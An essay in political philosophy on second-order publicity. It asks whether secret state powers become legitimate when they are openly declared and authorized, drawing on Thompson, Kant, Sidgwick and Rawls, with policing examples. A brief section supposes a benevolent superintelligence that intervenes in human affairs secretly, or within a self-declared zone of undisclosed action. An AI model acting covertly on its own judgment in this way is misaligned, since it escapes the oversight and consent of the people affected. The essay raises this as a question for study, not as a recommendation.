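# Second-order publicity: can secret powers be justified by openly declaring them?

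## Why secrecy is a problem for people who govern themselves

Second-order publicity is the idea, from democratic theory, that officials may use a power in secret if citizens know that the secrecy exists, know its limits, and have authorized it, directly or through their representatives. The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson developed it in the 1990s as a condition for acceptable secrets in a democracy. It applies to wars and spy agencies, but unmarked police vehicles are a simpler example.

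National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major roads, lends plain white lorry cabs to police forces under a scheme called Operation Tramline. The high seat lets officers look down into other vehicles and film drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. The scheme is public. The company's leaflet, *Operation Tramline* (2024), gives the number of cabs (three) and their purpose. The company also publishes a schedule, which in June 2026 listed Cleveland, Gwent and Essex from the 15th, then West Yorkshire, Leicestershire and South Wales from the 22nd, according to the transport news site Trans.info. Dorset Police's *Roads policing officers take to heavy goods vehicle to spot motoring offences* (2026) records 171 drivers reported for offences during five days of patrols. *National Highways celebrates 10 years of Operation Tramline* (Browne,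 2025) gives a total of more than 51,500 offences across 35 forces in the scheme's first ten years.

In the middle of June, a driver in Essex could know that a police lorry was about, what it looked like and what the officers in it were watching for, but not which white cab it was, on which road or at what hour. That missing information is a first-order secret, a particular act, fact or decision that someone withholds. Second-order publicity means that the public knows that officials keep certain things secret, who keeps them, why and within what limits, and has authorized this secrecy.

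Now suppose National Highways had lent out the same cabs with no leaflet and no schedule, and the police had never mentioned them. The lorry's position would be no more secret than before, but drivers would not know that there was anything to find out. This is second-order secrecy, which means hiding the fact that something is being kept secret. Legal scholars call a secret "deep" if people don't know it exists and "shallow" if they do. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applied these terms to governments.

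### The accountability conflict

Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy, but may be entitled to secrecy*, describes democratic government with a model common in political theory. Citizens are the principals, the government and the legislature are agents who act for them, and the agents owe citizens an account of how they are doing so. That account is useful to citizens only if they can check it, and secrecy makes checking harder.

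Citizens have roughly three ways to check their government, and *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007) examines what each requires. Elections are supposed to remove bad governments, but voters and rival candidates must first know what a government did. Public opinion is a check only if people can form their opinions independently of the officials they are judging. Public debate requires reasons and evidence that everyone can examine. As an example of debate without such evidence, Sagar cites Alberto Gonzales, then US Attorney General, who defended warrantless surveillance by saying that the programme had been extremely helpful in protecting America from terrorist attacks, but that he could give no examples because it was classified. A citizen who doubted this had no evidence with which to dispute it. Sagar points out that the public also cannot dismiss every argument that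 rests on hidden information, because it allows state secrecy on the understanding that some information has to stay hidden.

The other half of the conflict is that some policies fail if people know too much about them, including policies that citizens very much want. The entry *Publicity* (2005) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state that announces the date of a police operation against a local mafia and finds all the mafiosi in hiding that day. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno 2017), a Harvard dissertation, mentions sobriety checkpoints, which police set up without notice to catch drunk drivers. Similarly, a government that reveals too early that it plans to devalue its currency can expect turmoil in the markets.

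In these cases the secrecy serves the same people it keeps uninformed. Most voters want the mafia arrested and drunk drivers off the road. But a voter who wants to judge a particular raid beforehand needs to know when and where it will happen, and the government can't tell voters without also telling the mafia, which would make the raid fail. If the government keeps the raid secret, voters have to take it on trust. People who govern themselves want both to supervise the police and to see them succeed. Thompson describes this as a conflict within the democratic process, not between democracy and an outside value such as security, and Sagar adopts this description.

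Delaying disclosure helps somewhat. Bruno observes that officials can keep something confidential for a time and disclose it later, which is more or less what Dorset Police did when they published the results of their week in the lorry. Delay helps less with methods that the police use repeatedly because, as Bruno also notes, explaining after an arrest exactly how an informant worked may spoil the next case. A review after a bad raid also comes too late to stop it, and can only lead to punishment or prevent another bad raid.

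Someone must also decide what has to stay secret. That requires estimating the harm disclosure would do, which nobody can do in public without giving away the information. So the job falls to the executive, the body that citizens wanted to check. Sagar compares this to asking the suspect to provide the evidence. The comparison is a little unfair to honest officials, but citizens can't confirm that officials are honest.

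### Privacy, lies and complexity

Government secrecy overlaps with privacy, dishonesty and bureaucratic obscurity, and people often confuse it with them, but it is distinct from all three.

A private matter is nobody else's business, whereas a secret is something one party deliberately conceals from another, and it may well be the other party's business. Mokrosinska quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok's remark that a private garden need not be a secret garden, since passers-by may see it and still have no right to walk in. The difference matters because some writers have defended government secrecy as a form of privacy. Alan Westin argued in the 1960s that governments, like individuals, need periods out of public view to form their own judgment, and the legal scholar Andrew Murray later revived the argument. Mokrosinska is willing to grant that groups can have privacy, but she denies that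 a government can have it against its own citizens. She compares the government to a stockbroker, who uses her own expertise and makes her own decisions. If the broker loses all her client's money, she cannot reply that what she did with it was her private business, because the money was the client's. This seems right, and it puts the burden of explanation on the government. A police force that hides a lorry from drivers owes them a reason, even if it is short and obvious, while a householder who draws the curtains owes the neighbours none.

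Lying goes further than keeping a secret, because a liar tries to give people a false belief instead of just withholding a true one. The Tramline cab, a police vehicle that looks like an ordinary lorry, will certainly mislead the driver in the next lane, but National Highways has truthfully told the public that some plain white cabs have police officers in them. Denying that such vehicles existed would be quite different. The Chicago police made a similar denial about the Stingray, a device that imitates a phone mast so that nearby mobile phones connect to it and can be identified. The department told the press that it had none, but documents it later released in answer to a resident's request showed that it had owned the equipment for years. If a force says "we won't discuss our equipment", people can still take the question to a court or a city council. A false denial gives them a reason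 to stop asking, so it is incompatible with second-order publicity even if the police are right to use the equipment.

Complexity can leave citizens as ignorant as secrecy does, even when nobody is hiding anything. Bruno imagines an agency that broadcasts video of all its meetings but never explains its legal powers, its procedures or the scope of the decision in front of it. Viewers would struggle to make sense of what they saw, and Bruno concludes that officials owe the public explanation as well as disclosure. Secrecy in the sense that concerns Gutmann and Thompson is different because somebody knows the fact and intentionally withholds it. Only disclosure can supply a withheld fact, but more documents will not help people who cannot follow the ones they already have. In practice the two problems can mix, because an official may bury an embarrassing fact in ten thousand pages so that nobody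 finds it.

### Announcement and authorization

The Tramline example shows that a public body can be open about a secret power, but it does not follow that the body has a right to use that power. Drivers learn from the leaflet that the cabs exist, but they are not asked to agree to them. Any right the police have to patrol in disguise comes from the law that gives them their powers and the elected bodies they answer to.

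In California, announcing that police use unmarked cars for speed patrols would not be enough to authorize the practice. Section 40800 of the state's Vehicle Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*) requires officers whose main duty is traffic enforcement to wear a full uniform and, if they use a vehicle, to use one in a distinctive colour that the commissioner specifies. The legislature made exceptions, including for officers who work only on vehicle theft or hit-and-run cases. Under section 40804 (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 40804*), a traffic officer who makes an arrest from a car without that colour cannot testify in a speeding prosecution. Suppose a California traffic unit published a leaflet as frank as the British one, giving the number of its unmarked cars, their purpose and a weekly schedule. Even if every driver in the state read it, the officers still could not testify,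 because the legislature had considered the power and withheld it for ordinary speed patrols.

An announcement comes from whoever holds the power, and it informs people. Authorization comes from the people affected, or from their representatives, and gives someone a right to act that they did not have before. Those people must also have been able to refuse it. Mokrosinska gives an example that illustrates the difference, although she uses it for a slightly different purpose. Smith has a letter about the arrangements for your birthday party. If he merely hides it, he may be doing nothing wrong, but neither are you if you go looking for it. If you have asked him to keep the arrangements secret because you would enjoy the surprise, he has a right to conceal the letter and you have a duty to leave it alone. Smith could not have created that duty just by telling you that there is a letter and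 you may not read it.

The birthday example is easier than the political case. You decide about your own birthday, whereas an electorate decides through representatives and by majority, and a secret power keeps information even from the citizens who voted against it. Second-order publicity also requires both authorization and announcement. If a legislative committee approves a programme behind closed doors, some representatives have agreed to it, but the public does not know there was anything to agree to.

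Governments often offer a different defence, that secrecy is necessary. Mokrosinska examines it in a more recent essay, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. She allows that secrecy may sometimes be necessary and asks whether that is enough to make it legitimate. Its defenders usually need some form of "threshold deontology", the view that a moral rule binds until obeying it would cause more than a certain amount of harm. On this view, officials must account for themselves unless doing so would harm security beyond that threshold. She objects that each new unforeseen threat is a reason to lower the threshold, and that the officials who want the secrecy are the ones who describe the threat. She cites the British government's use of a veto meant for exceptional cases to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner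 remarked that the most significant minutes would, by definition, always count as exceptional.

She concludes that necessity cannot give a state the authority to break the principles that limit its power. At most, a community may later find no reason to regret what its officials did. The argument is strongest against emergency powers whose holders also decide when there is an emergency. It has less force against something like an unmarked lorry, because there is no crisis and a legislature has time to write down what the police may hide, as California's did when it listed its exceptions. But it does show why citizens must make some decision before a government can claim they have allowed a power, even if the government needs that power and has told them about it.

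### The same choice for a superintelligence

A similar choice arises for a superintelligence, an AI system that would far outperform the best human minds in practically every field. Suppose one existed and had benevolent aims. It could disclose everything it did, or it could act entirely in secret, so that people never learned it was intervening in their affairs. Or it could publish a declared zone, a class of situations in which it may intervene without disclosing each intervention, and act openly everywhere else. This third design looks like a compromise because it leaves room for help that would fail if people knew of it in advance, such as quietly disrupting a planned attack, while people would still know that hidden help exists and where it is supposed to stop. The declaration would be an announcement, which leaves open who could authorize such a zone and how.

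## Must the rule about secrets itself be public? Kant and Sidgwick

Arguments that the rules for official secrecy must themselves be public usually start from a test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's essay on how states could end war. The best-known opposing argument comes from the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought some moral rules do the most good when few people know about them.

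### Kant's test

Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "when I am short of money, I will borrow and not repay". To apply the test, you imagine that everyone knows your maxim. The action is wrong if their knowing it would defeat your purpose or inevitably turn everyone against you.

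Kant imagines a large state whose territory is split in two by a small neighbour, and whose maxim is to annex small states that are in the way. If it announced this, the small states would unite or rival powers would compete for the same land, so the plan can work only if the state conceals it. Kant took this as a sign that the plan was unjust. He made the same argument about a state that signs treaties but means to drop them whenever its survival is at stake, since nobody who knew this would ally with it.

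Kant's test doesn't require that the action itself could be public. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a police raid on the mafia, a maxim that includes the date fails the test. But the police could act on a more general maxim, that they may search suspected premises without notice when they have evidence of a crime. A gang that knows this rule still doesn't know when the police are coming. Kant's test allows the police to keep the date as a first-order secret under a public rule.

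The result of Kant's test depends on how generally the maxim is worded, and Kant did not say how general it should be. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a case from the legal philosopher David Luban. Suppose the courts' real aim were to keep the peace, but they let people believe it was justice, because people accept a judgment more readily if they think it is just. That maxim fails the test, because publishing it would end the belief it depends on. But the courts could publish a more general maxim without defeating their purpose, such as that officials should let people think they are pursuing one legitimate goal when that is the best way to pursue another. The same deception would then pass. An official can make almost any secret pass by wording the maxim abstractly enough.

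It is also unclear why self-defeat should be a sign of injustice. Announcing the date of the raid would ruin it, but hardly anyone thinks this makes the raid wrong. Luban suggests that self-defeat counts against a maxim only if whatever frustrates it rests at least partly on morally justified grounds. Small states that unite against annexation have such grounds, unlike mafiosi who go into hiding. This seems right, but it makes the test less independent than Kant hoped, because you need some idea of who is in the right before you can apply it.

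### Rules that could be public and rules that are

Kant's test is a thought experiment. A king could carry it out alone, decide that his rule would survive publication, and still keep it secret. Philosophers call this hypothetical publicity, as opposed to actual publicity, where people know the rule. On the usual reading, the imagined public consists of ideally rational people, who would not reject a fair rule out of prejudice or confusion as real people might.

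Taken strictly, then, the test does not rule out second-order secrecy. Luban's *The Publicity Principle* (1996) connects the two kinds of publicity with an argument about incentives. We want officials to make policies that could withstand publicity, and the best way to get such policies is to make it more likely that they will actually be made public. An official who expects to publish a rule has a reason to test it honestly, because other people will be able to check his judgment, which they can't do if the rule stays secret.

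Luban's argument needs only the assumption that officials judge themselves too kindly when no one else is judging, and does not depend on Kant having valued actual publicity for its own sake. Zinkin (2016) makes the more ambitious claim that Kant's moral philosophy contains a duty not to keep our maxims secret, and that openness about them is how people can deal with evil in an imperfect world. Luban's version is easier to defend because it assumes less. After Luban, Pozen used Kant's idea against deep secrets, and Thompson's condition for acceptable secrecy requires actual publicity.

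### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

As a utilitarian, Sidgwick thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness for everyone affected. Utilitarians generally support rules such as the one against lying because following them usually promotes happiness, but any rule will sometimes do more harm than good. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) asked when a utilitarian may make an exception.

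Some exceptions could be announced to everyone without harm. For example, a voter might lie about how he voted to protect the secrecy of the ballot. The same reasons apply to every voter, so he is following a more complicated general rule and should be glad if others follow it too. The difficult exceptions do good only as long as few people make them. Sidgwick compares them to a single traveller crossing a bridge that would collapse under an army. It would be strange to say that the traveller's crossing tends to destroy the bridge.

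Exceptions of this sort do not always need secrecy, and Sidgwick explains why by comparing celibacy with lying. If everyone refused to have children, humanity would die out. Society can still openly permit celibacy, because the permission doesn't weaken the desires that lead most people to marry. But people refrain from lying largely because they believe it is wrong, and if everyone agreed that people may lie when they like, that belief would "decay and vanish". A useful lie therefore depends on other people continuing to disapprove of lies.

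Kant also required that a person be able to will his maxim as a universal law, and the occasional liar seems to fail this requirement. Sidgwick replied by adding a condition to the maxim, so that it permits lying where one believes few others will lie. Anyone in the same position could adopt that principle. This may satisfy the demand for a universal law, but the liar still fails the publicity test. If everyone knew that people lie whenever they expect few others to, they would trust each other less, and the lies would stop working.

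Sidgwick accepted that consequence and concluded that it may be right to do secretly, or recommend in private, what it would be wrong to do or advocate openly, and right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. This view is known as esoteric morality. In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi calls a moral theory esoteric if the theory itself, supposing it is true, gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and reason from it.

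Sidgwick then argued that if most people thought secrecy could make an otherwise wrong act right, they would have an excuse for hiding their misdeeds. So he concluded that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". He published this principle of second-order secrecy in a book that had reached its seventh edition by 1907.

Sidgwick thought it could be useful for the public to condemn a person for doing something right, and his view of rebellion shows how far this is from Kant. Kant thought rebellion was always wrong, because a people could not announce a right to revolt while setting up a ruler with authority over them. Sidgwick thought rebellion was sometimes necessary, but that the public should still condemn rebels as wrong, since otherwise people would revolt without good reason.

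Sidgwick thought such cases were rare, and that a conscientious person could seldom be sure of having found one. Social disapproval only works on acts that people know about, and concealment damages the habit of telling the truth. He also noticed that professions that quietly relax a moral rule usually do so for their members' convenience. In a community of enlightened utilitarians, he thought, the need for secrecy would vanish. The philosopher Adrian Piper disagreed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If people knew that everyone would break a promise whenever the utilitarian calculation favoured it, they could not predict one another well enough to cooperate, so even ideal utilitarians might have a use for secrets.

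### Government House

The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The philosopher Peter Singer explains the phrase in an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, excerpted in the economist Bryan Caplan's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* on the blog Bet On It. In his account, the governors teach the local people simple rules, supposedly for their own good, and quietly break those rules when they think it best. Luban considered Sidgwick's version worse, because it also hides that an enlightened few are suppressing anything, and called it "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

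Singer, one of Sidgwick's defenders, argues with de Lazari-Radek in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010) that consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences alone, have to accept some esoteric morality. They apply this to a notorious case in which a surgeon could let a patient die during a delicate brain operation, without anyone suspecting her, and use the organs to save four others. They accept that killing the patient would be right in those circumstances only if the surgeon could expect perfect secrecy, and they say that no one should recommend it. In their view, this dependence on secrecy explains why the conclusion looks so unacceptable.

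Their example about charity is much milder than the one about the surgeon. If philosophers tell people to give away everything they can spare, many may give up on ethics altogether, and asking for 10% of income might raise more money. Singer agreed with Walker that this would be esoteric morality, but said he would explain the reasoning to anyone who questioned the figure.

Singer replies to Williams that the colonial assumption of superiority is objectionable but not inherent in esoteric morality. He is right about race and empire. But he and de Lazari-Radek also defend the tenet that some people know better than others what it is right to do, and the governor's subjects would dispute that. Luban points out that leaders aren't necessarily wise just because both leaders and wise people are few. Before giving up publicity because leaders know best, we need evidence that the way a society selects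 them favours good judgment. The surgeon case can't provide that evidence, because the surgeon is right by stipulation about the operation, the organs and the secrecy.

Defending esoteric morality in public may also make readers wonder which of the defender's other statements he believes. In Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan cites the 2010 paper as evidence that Singer's modest public demands on donors conceal a more extreme view. Singer told Walker that he had not endorsed the 10% guideline for some years, and that his published scale rises to a third of income for high earners, though he thinks the very wealthy should give more. Walker also asked for a historical example of a noble lie that had worked, and Singer couldn't think of one on the spot. This proves little because, as Walker said, successful noble lies stay hidden, but for the same reason nobody can check how often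 they succeed.

### Rawls's condition and Kogelmann's doubts

The American philosopher John Rawls made publicity a condition of justice. Citizens must know the principles that govern their institutions, know that others know them, and so on. This excludes any principle that works only if some citizens don't know about it, such as Sidgwick's. Supporters of the condition argue that people can't freely accept constraints they don't know about, and that institutions last longer when people can see that they are just. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) defends a similar requirement against de Lazari-Radek and Singer. He argues that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others.

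Rawls also wanted people to be able to verify that others comply with the principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this as a demand about overall compliance. In its example, you can tell whether people in your town generally drop litter without watching each of them. This interpretation leaves some room for secret powers. Police forces can, for example, publish how many drivers they caught from an unmarked lorry without revealing where it will be tomorrow.

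Brian Kogelmann thinks philosophers have taken the value of publicity too much for granted. In *Secret Government* (2021), he argues that many arguments for transparency are weak, and that its drawbacks are as weighty as the stronger ones. In the chapter *Democracy Thrives in Darkness*, he proposes that legislators vote by secret ballot for the sake of political equality. He also defends closed debate, because politicians find it easier to compromise when voters can't see them change their minds. Jimmy Alfonso Licon, in an essay on the book for the Independent Institute, quotes Kogelmann's example of a constitutional convention where the public learned only the result.

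These proposals do not support Sidgwick's position, because everyone would know that a legislature had adopted a secret ballot, and only the individual votes would be hidden. The chapter *Government House Moral Theory* comes closer to his position. There Kogelmann tries to build arguments from Williams's work that officials may never hide the moral theory behind their policies, and concludes that none of them succeeds. A general ban on hidden reasons may therefore lack a good foundation. But Luban's separate worry, about officials who judge their own secret rules, does not depend on a general ban.

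### A ruler who opens letters

Suppose the law in a city forbids officials to open private letters. The ruler hears of a plot to poison the wells, secretly orders an official to open one letter, stops the plot and tells nobody. Everyone in the city is better off.

Whether she passes Kant's test depends on her maxim. Perhaps it was to forbid opening letters but secretly open them whenever she judged that this would do more good than harm. If her subjects knew this, they would stop relying on the law, and honest people as well as poisoners would keep anything sensitive out of the post. The honest people would also be justified in this, since she had promised them protection she was not giving. So the maxim fails even with Luban's amendment, and she acted wrongly although the result was good.

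She could have acted on another rule, that officials may open a letter if a judge finds evidence of a threat to life, and must tell the writer when the danger is over. Poisoners who knew this might write more carefully, but they couldn't tell whether anyone was reading their letters, and other people could go on writing much as before. The official would still open the same letter in secret, but under a rule that the ruler could publish. Unfortunately, she could also claim that her maxim had always been "protect the people", which nobody would oppose, and Kant left no instruction that would stop her.

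On Sidgwick's view, an official deciding whether to open a letter secretly should estimate how much good it would do, whether the secret would hold, whether others would imitate her, and how the deception would affect her own honesty. If these estimates are favourable enough, she is right to open it. She may also be right to keep the rule against opening letters in force, to let people condemn officials who break it, and to keep quiet about the reasoning that excuses her.

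But the ruler makes all these estimates herself. If she is too optimistic, or opens ten more letters for worse reasons, her subjects can't object because they don't know. Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Publicity*, complains that secret rules for secrecy let officials conceal that they have given themselves permission, which puts their decisions beyond oversight. A utilitarian should count that as a serious drawback. Unless rulers are unusually reliable, the rule that includes a judge will probably do better even by Sidgwick's standard.

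Even if she does publish that rule, passing Kant's test would not show that it is just. Kant said explicitly that the test is only negative, which means it can only show that a maxim is wrong. His reason was that someone with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans. A ruler who can crush any revolt can safely announce that he will execute the ringleaders, and the stronger he is, the more maxims he can safely publish. Kant did add a second, affirmative principle, that maxims which *need* publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics. It doesn't help here, because a rule for opening letters works at least as well if nobody has heard of it.

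Passing the test does not authorize the ruler either. Kant's test concerns what would happen if people knew the rule, so a rule can pass even if nobody has asked them, or their representatives, to agree to it. A rule allowing disguised traffic patrols evidently survives publication in Britain. It would probably survive in California too, although the legislature there has refused to allow it for ordinary speed patrols.

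## Thompson's condition for acceptable secrecy

Citizens need to know something about a secret policy before they can authorize it, but telling them may defeat the policy. Thompson (1999) looked for a way out of this difficulty in *Democratic Secrecy*, which was reprinted in *Restoring Responsibility* (Thompson, 2004). The article begins with the scale of American secrecy at the time. Officials were creating more than three and a half million new secrets a year. About three million people in government and private industry had the authority to classify documents, and many of them could classify a document without signing their names, just because it quoted from a classified one.

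### A policy that voters cannot examine

Thompson starts from the conflict between accountability and effective policy. In some cases, he writes, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". For example, if a government asks voters whether it may raid a certain house on Tuesday, it warns the people inside. Pozen notes that Thompson called this the "Heisenberg uncertainty principle", after the principle in physics that popular accounts often explain by saying that measuring a particle disturbs it.

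The comparison slightly overstates the problem, because physicists can't get around Heisenberg's limit but a government can often get around its own. Thompson's solution depends on the government being able to get a useful answer by asking voters a more general question, such as whether the police may raid houses without notice.

A democracy could also give up the policy, or give up accountability for it. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, describes how Thompson seeks a middle course, lifting the veil "just enough" for citizens to keep some control. One way is to keep secrets only for a limited time, but the wait for disclosure may be long. Chinen gives the example of intelligence sources. If a government has broken another country's codes, publishing what it has learned would inform voters now but stop it from learning anything more. Voters might sensibly accept being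 less informed today to be better informed later. But the same argument will apply next year, so the disclosure may never come.

Thompson also gives three examples of partial secrets. In the first, courts repeat the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse, although the law accepts several defences based on ignorance. The public hears the strict rule, which encourages people to learn the law, while judges apply a more lenient one. Thompson calls this "acoustic separation". The second is "don't ask, don't tell", the American policy of the time that let gay people serve in the armed forces if they kept quiet about being gay. The third is silence about embarrassing facts in a politician's private life that are irrelevant to the merits of the policies the politician supports.

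These examples don't help much with a police raid or a spy. Acoustic separation is also uncomfortably close to Sidgwick's idea that the public should keep believing in a rule while a few people know its exceptions, although anyone can find the defences in a law book. Thompson's article puts partial secrecy last, as an option when even a general public discussion would ruin a policy.

Thompson's main answer is that first-order secrecy "requires second-order publicity" about the decision to keep something secret. Officials may keep the secret, for a time or in part, if the public can debate whether they should. Chinen quotes a fuller version with two requirements. The secret must promote democratic discussion of the merits of a policy, and citizens and their accountable representatives must be able to deliberate about whether it does. The first requirement suits closed negotiations, where privacy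 may help people discuss a policy properly. It is harder to apply to an unmarked police lorry, which catches drivers on their phones but doesn't promote discussion. For such secrets, the criterion Thompson published with Gutmann three years earlier is more useful.

### The four clauses

Gutmann and Thompson set out the criterion in their book *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), and Sagar quotes it in full. It has four clauses:

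- Officials may hide the details of a policy, but the public must know what the policy is.
- The public must also know that officials are hiding details.
- Before the policy takes effect, citizens must be able to judge whether there is good reason for it.
- Once officials have carried it out, citizens must be able to examine the details.

The purpose is to give citizens a chance to challenge the people who keep a secret and, ultimately, to decide whether they should keep it.

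A sobriety checkpoint can satisfy all four clauses. Suppose a city council votes, after a public debate, to let the police stop drivers at random and test their breath. The police say that they won't reveal the times and places beforehand. Every January they publish where they set up checkpoints, how many drivers they stopped and how many were drunk. As Bruno points out, a police chief can explain all this without making the checkpoints less effective. Changing one feature of the example at a time shows why each clause is there.

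Suppose the council had approved only "a special road operation", and the police refused to say what it was. Residents would know the police were keeping something from them, and they would still get a vote and a list of places in January. But they wouldn't know whether they had agreed to breath tests or to searches for drugs. The American classification system once had a similar defect. Everyone knew that officials stamped documents secret, but Thompson notes that until shortly before he wrote, the rules and criteria for classification were secret too. Citizens could complain that there were too many secrets, but they couldn't argue that an official had broken the rules. The first clause also supports the third, because a vote in advance has little value if people can't tell what they are voting on.

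The police could instead be frank about the breath tests and only pretend to be frank about the details. Suppose they publish twelve locations every week and secretly run three more. The January list will include all fifteen, but until then nobody asks about the other three, because everyone thinks the published list is complete. Citizens have lost the opportunity to challenge the secret, although they know the policy and voted for it. The stakes are much higher in Pozen's example of a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. The public may know that its government wants the prime minister gone, but if nobody suspects a plot, people will attribute his death to chance or the wrong cause and have no reason to question the CIA.

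If the police chief starts the checkpoints without asking the council and announces them the same morning, the policy fails only the third clause. Drivers know about the policy and the secrecy, and they will get their report in January. But by the time the council can object, officers will have stopped several hundred people under a power that nobody had authorized.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the Obama administration negotiated with other Pacific countries, is a less clear-cut case. The public knew about the talks and knew that the drafts were confidential. Under the "fast track" procedure, Congress had committed itself to voting yes or no on the final text, without amendments, within ninety days and after at most twenty hours of debate in each chamber. Bruno thinks this was probably long enough for public debate. He objects that Congress gave up its power to amend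 the agreement while the text was still hidden from the public, even though rejecting the whole agreement would have serious drawbacks and there would be no second chance to negotiate. Citizens would still have been able to decide in advance, but their choice would have been much narrower than usual. The United States withdrew in January 2017, before Congress had voted.

Finally, suppose the police never publish the January list. The council approved random stops, but officers set up nearly every checkpoint in one poor district. People who live there may suspect this but can't prove it, and the council keeps renewing a policy that differs from the one it approved. The dispute over the British Cabinet minutes from March 2003 comes close to isolating this clause. The public knew that the government proposed to invade Iraq and that Cabinet meetings were confidential, and the House of Commons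 voted before the invasion. But in 2012 the government was still refusing to release the minutes. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) quotes the Attorney General's reason, that ministers must have the confidence "to challenge each other in private". That is a good reason for closing the meeting but a weaker one for withholding the minutes nine years later, although future ministers might speak less freely if they expected their words to be published.

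The criterion sets no deadline for the review. Bruno mentions declassification policies that default to publication after twenty-five or thirty years. By then, as Chinen observes, it may be decades too late to hold the decision-makers to account. Voters can do little with a review that comes after everyone responsible has retired.

Pozen divides the same process into three successive stages. At Time One, a people decides how much openness to give up. At Time Two, officials act in secret, and the public may not know whether it would approve of what they are doing. At Time Three, people find out and judge. Pozen admits there is a tension in this, but compares it to the way any self-governing people binds itself by laws. Under a constitution, too, past decisions limit what people can do now.

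Meeting all four clauses would not make a policy just. Sagar illustrates the criterion with secret prisons. The government would need citizens' approval to have such prisons, but would not have to discuss any particular one. Frightened voters might well approve, and the secrecy would then be acceptable by this standard even if the prisons were cruel. Sagar himself objects on different grounds, doubting that the criterion can restrain an executive that also judges how much explanation is safe.

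### Where the condition runs out

Thompson himself thought that second-order publicity fails when even a general discussion of a policy makes the policy useless, or when the policy is open to discussion but the discussion misses the important point. Thompson calls accountability "context sensitive" when the controversial part of a policy is specific to one case, officials can't reveal it without undermining the policy, and its effects are irreversible.

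American codebreaking before the attack on Pearl Harbor, which Chinen discusses in another connection, can illustrate the second kind. By 1940 the United States could read Japan's diplomatic messages. Some historians argue that the commanders at Pearl Harbor did not receive all the relevant messages, partly because officials were protecting the source. Others say that what they did receive should have been warning enough. Suppose Americans had publicly debated the matter beforehand and agreed that officials should protect codebreaking, even if doing so caused some harm. They would still not have decided whether to keep a particular message from a particular admiral in December 1941. Nobody could have asked them without alerting Japan, and a later review could not have undone the deaths.

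For such cases, Thompson sees only two feasible solutions. Citizens can rely on trusted representatives to review the policy in private, or debate it publicly in general terms. He concedes that neither usually provides adequate accountability, and takes this as a further reason to design more open institutions. Chinen is more pessimistic about the public debate, because governments can easily manipulate a discussion in very general terms. The condition therefore works best for powers that officials use often and in much the same way, such as checkpoints, where approving the policy covers most of what officials do. It is weakest for single decisions with very high stakes, which are often the ones citizens would most like to control.

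### Necessity and consent

Thompson says that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the "very same democratic values" as the reasons against it. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds it unclear which values these are. Thompson appeals to accountability when he argues for openness, but he defends secrecy on two other grounds, that it is necessary and that there is second-order publicity about it. Second-order publicity does serve accountability, but it limits secrecy rather than giving a reason for it. Necessity does give a reason, but an absolute monarch could appeal to it just as well as a democrat.

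Mokrosinska suggests that Thompson may be relying on hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give if they were asked. He remarks that the policies publicity would ruin may be ones that citizens would consent to "if they had the opportunity". If he is relying on it, hypothetical consent could support both sides of his argument. People who would agree to an unannounced raid on a violent gang would presumably also want the police to answer for it afterwards. This is only Mokrosinska's guess about what Thompson meant. Her own defence of secrecy relies on content-independent authority, a right to rule that does not depend on the merits of each decision.

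It is a plausible guess, but it gives Thompson a new problem, because hypothetical consent has the same weakness as Kant's test. An official can apply either one alone and give herself the answer she wants. Pozen similarly argues that people who keep secrets can never be completely sure their decisions would survive publicity. Second-order publicity solves part of this problem. If citizens have actually approved unannounced raids on houses where a judge finds evidence of violent crime, the police don't have to imagine whether the public accepts such raids. They only have to judge whether a particular house fits what the public approved. The more precisely citizens define the policy, the less officials have to imagine. Pozen concludes that when the public expressly grants a power to keep certain secrets, and officials use it faithfully and submit to review, the result is a victory for democracy,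 not just a concession to necessity.

This reading also helps with Mokrosinska's criticism of necessity. In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, she separates two arguments that governments use, that the state needs secrecy to survive and that it needs secrecy to act effectively. For the second, she quotes Thompson's remark that some policies would fail if they were public. That argument covers far more, including currency devaluations, undercover policing and closed-door bargaining between politicians, but the first is also being applied to more cases as governments describe migration, energy and public health as matters of national security. She objects only to necessity as the sole ground, and does not deny that a necessary secret could be legitimate for some other reason. Thompson's condition can supply one, because under it a secret's authority comes from citizens' decision to authorize it,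 and necessity is a reason for them to do so.

### Secrecy and openness as partners

Bruno, whose dissertation Thompson supervised, calls secrecy and openness a "democratic dyad", a pair of practices that can support each other. He thinks it is a mistake to treat them as opposites that a democracy must balance. In an election, for example, officials may record who voted, while the ballot conceals how they voted. Bruno also describes how American orchestras began to hire many more women in the 1970s and 1980s, once they put a screen in front of candidates at auditions and laid carpet to muffle the sound of heels. The selection committees then judged only the music. The orchestras hid each candidate's sex in order to treat candidates equally, and they did so with a screen that everyone in the room could see.

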